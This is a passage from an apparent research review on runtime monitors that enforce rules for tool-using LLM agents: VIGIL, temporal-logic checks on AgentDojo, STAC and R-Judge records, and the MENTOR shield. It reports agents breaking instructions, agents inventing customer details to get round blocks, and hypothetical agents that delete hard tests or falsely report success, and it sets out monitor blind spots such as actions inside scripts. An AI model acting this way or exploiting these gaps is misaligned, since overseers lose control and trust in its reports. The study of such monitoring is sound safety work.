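The sample probably favours VIGIL somewhat. Li and colleagues first used a language model to filter about 4,000 of the candidate trajectories, keeping only those whose instructions contained an enforceable rule, so the 96% detection rate is weak evidence of how well VIGIL handles rules that are hard to formalise.

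VIGIL missed one violation because the agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file. The rules required a check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script, where VIGIL records nothing. One of the false alarms occurred because the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

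Li and colleagues also monitored 216 trajectories of agents using published skills, with harmless stand-ins for external programs. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One agent ran deployment commands without the required version check. Another overwrote a file despite instructions never to do so.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is a bigger problem when violations are rare. If one trajectory in a hundred contained a violation, only about 9% of VIGIL's alarms would be correct.

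### What the records leave out

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to trajectories that other researchers had published. The rules require approval before an agent destroys something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes a device or its settings. An existing temporal-logic monitor checked the records without running any agent.

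| Records | Harmful trajectories flagged | Harmless trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | – |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

In the harmful trajectories from AgentDojo and STAC, someone had manipulated the agent. A monitor that interrupts almost 30% of harmless work is impractical, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these rules only to select cases for human review.

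They attribute the false alarms mainly to the records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo trajectories contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the harmful trajectories and 79.2% of the harmless ones, because paying people is an ordinary part of the job. Adding a field for approvals would not help, because each AgentDojo trajectory has only one user message, which states the task, and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In another benchmark, τ-bench, agents converse with the user, and in 52.5% of 1,980 trajectories the user gives permission before the agent changes something. But τ-bench does not mark which trajectories are harmful, so it cannot be used to measure how well the rules detect harm.

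The records also contain no times, so they can't be used to check whether consent was less than 24 hours old. They don't describe the state of the system before and after each call, or mark which actions are reversible. More specific rules worked better where the records contained useful history. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the user's account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%.

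Kekatos and colleagues identified actions and approvals by looking for keywords in tool names, and even this simple labelling caused mistakes. The keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched tools with "Slack" in their names, so the monitor at first counted them as approvals. In one STAC trajectory, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The monitor counted the first call as an approval, although the name does not show that a person confirmed anything.

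### Guidance as well as blocking

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. They consider monitoring during operation the most mature way to enforce rules, and they see translating requirements into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. A model trained for the task reached 34.2%, and newer models may do better.

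Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions on customer-service tasks, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, the agents often looked for another unsafe way to finish, for instance by inventing customer details. The study used two fairly small models, which might have failed many of these tasks anyway. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one, the lowest certainty rating. Their first search missed at least ten relevant studies, which they found when they repeated it.

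Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR to tell the agent what to do next as well as what not to do. In their example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. A language model translates the manual into LTL formulas, and MENTOR turns these into a game between the agent and its environment, like the game behind a conventional shield. In each state of the game, it marks two kinds of calls:

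- unsafe calls, after which the agent can no longer be sure of complying
- progressing calls, which help to fulfil an open duty, such as booking the trip that the user requested

If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance first. If MENTOR can access a model's token probabilities, it can also prevent the model from writing an unsafe call and make calls that make progress more likely.

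An agent that checks the distance and then stops has done nothing forbidden, but the user still has no ticket. MENTOR therefore refuses the final call while a duty is unfulfilled, and the agent gets a reminder of the duty and a suggestion for fulfilling it. Schneider showed that halting a program cannot make it provide a service, and this still applies because the agent may keep making useless calls until it reaches a preset limit.

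Anand and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the manual in all five attempts. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, rose from 0% to 76% on banking tasks. Other monitors helped less, often because the agent kept repeating a call they had blocked.

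MENTOR does not guarantee that the agent follows the manual. The formulas may be wrong, although a second language model tests them on examples before use. A third model turns the user's request and some of the tools' outputs into labels, and it can make mistakes too.

### Labelling "deceive"

Most of the rules in these studies concern security and procedure. For example, the agent has to validate a file before using it, check a version before deploying software, or get approval before making a payment. Some also have a moral purpose, since asking before deleting people's work shows respect for them, but they are still written in terms of events that software can record.

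The temporal logic would work just as well for moral rules. "Never deceive the user" has the same form as "never delete the database". Asking for consent is a precedence rule, since the request must come before the action, and keeping a promise is a response rule with a deadline. The difficulty is determining when a moral label is true.

The R-Judge results in the table above give some idea of the size of this problem. The five rules flagged unsafe trajectories only slightly more often than safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe cases depended on the meaning of a text, as with misinformation, bad advice and breaches of privacy. For example, an agent makes the same call whether the message it sends is true or false, so a rule that checks only the call can't tell the two apart.

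Deception is harder to recognise than falsehood. An agent that sends a false message may be mistaken, or it may be writing a story that the user asked for. An agent can also deceive with a true statement, for example by saying "I found no errors" when it did not look for any. A monitor for deception would need information about what the agent said, what it had reason to believe, and what the user was likely to conclude. A record of the trajectory contains the agent's statements and some evidence of what it had reason to believe, but very little about the user's likely conclusions.

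A designer can replace the moral term with a narrower one that is easier to check. For a programming agent, the rule could be "after changing the code, do not report that the tests passed until they have passed again". This fits VIGIL's "until" form. The monitor can recognise the change and the successful test from tool calls, so only the agent's report needs interpretation. Xiao and colleagues include a label that is true when the model's output matches a text pattern. The pattern "tests passed" would catch a lie in those words, but it would miss "everything works now" and wrongly flag "I can't confirm that the tests passed". A language model could label such sentences more accurately, but then the rule would depend on a fallible classifier, as in the text adventures. MENTOR avoids this problem by checking only tool calls, so it would not detect an agent that follows the travel manual but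 lies to the user about the price.

Even a perfect monitor for this rule would miss an agent that deletes the difficult tests, runs the rest and truthfully reports that they passed. The designer could add a rule against deleting tests, but the list would cover only the kinds of deception someone had thought of.

Moral rewards face the same difficulty, because a penalty for deception requires the same label. Tennant and colleagues could penalise defection because the game defines it, but their test on other games showed that such a definition can easily lose its moral meaning in a different game.

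The approval rule has a milder version of this problem. Suppose file A belongs to a colleague who never agreed to its deletion, or the user approved the deletion without realising that it was the only copy. "Approved" is true in both cases, so VIGIL would allow the agent to delete the file. Moral consent has to come from the right person, who has to understand what they are agreeing to. If the system records who owns each file, the designer can require the owner's approval. The designer can also require the agent to warn the owner that no other copy exists, but the record will not show whether the owner understood the warning.
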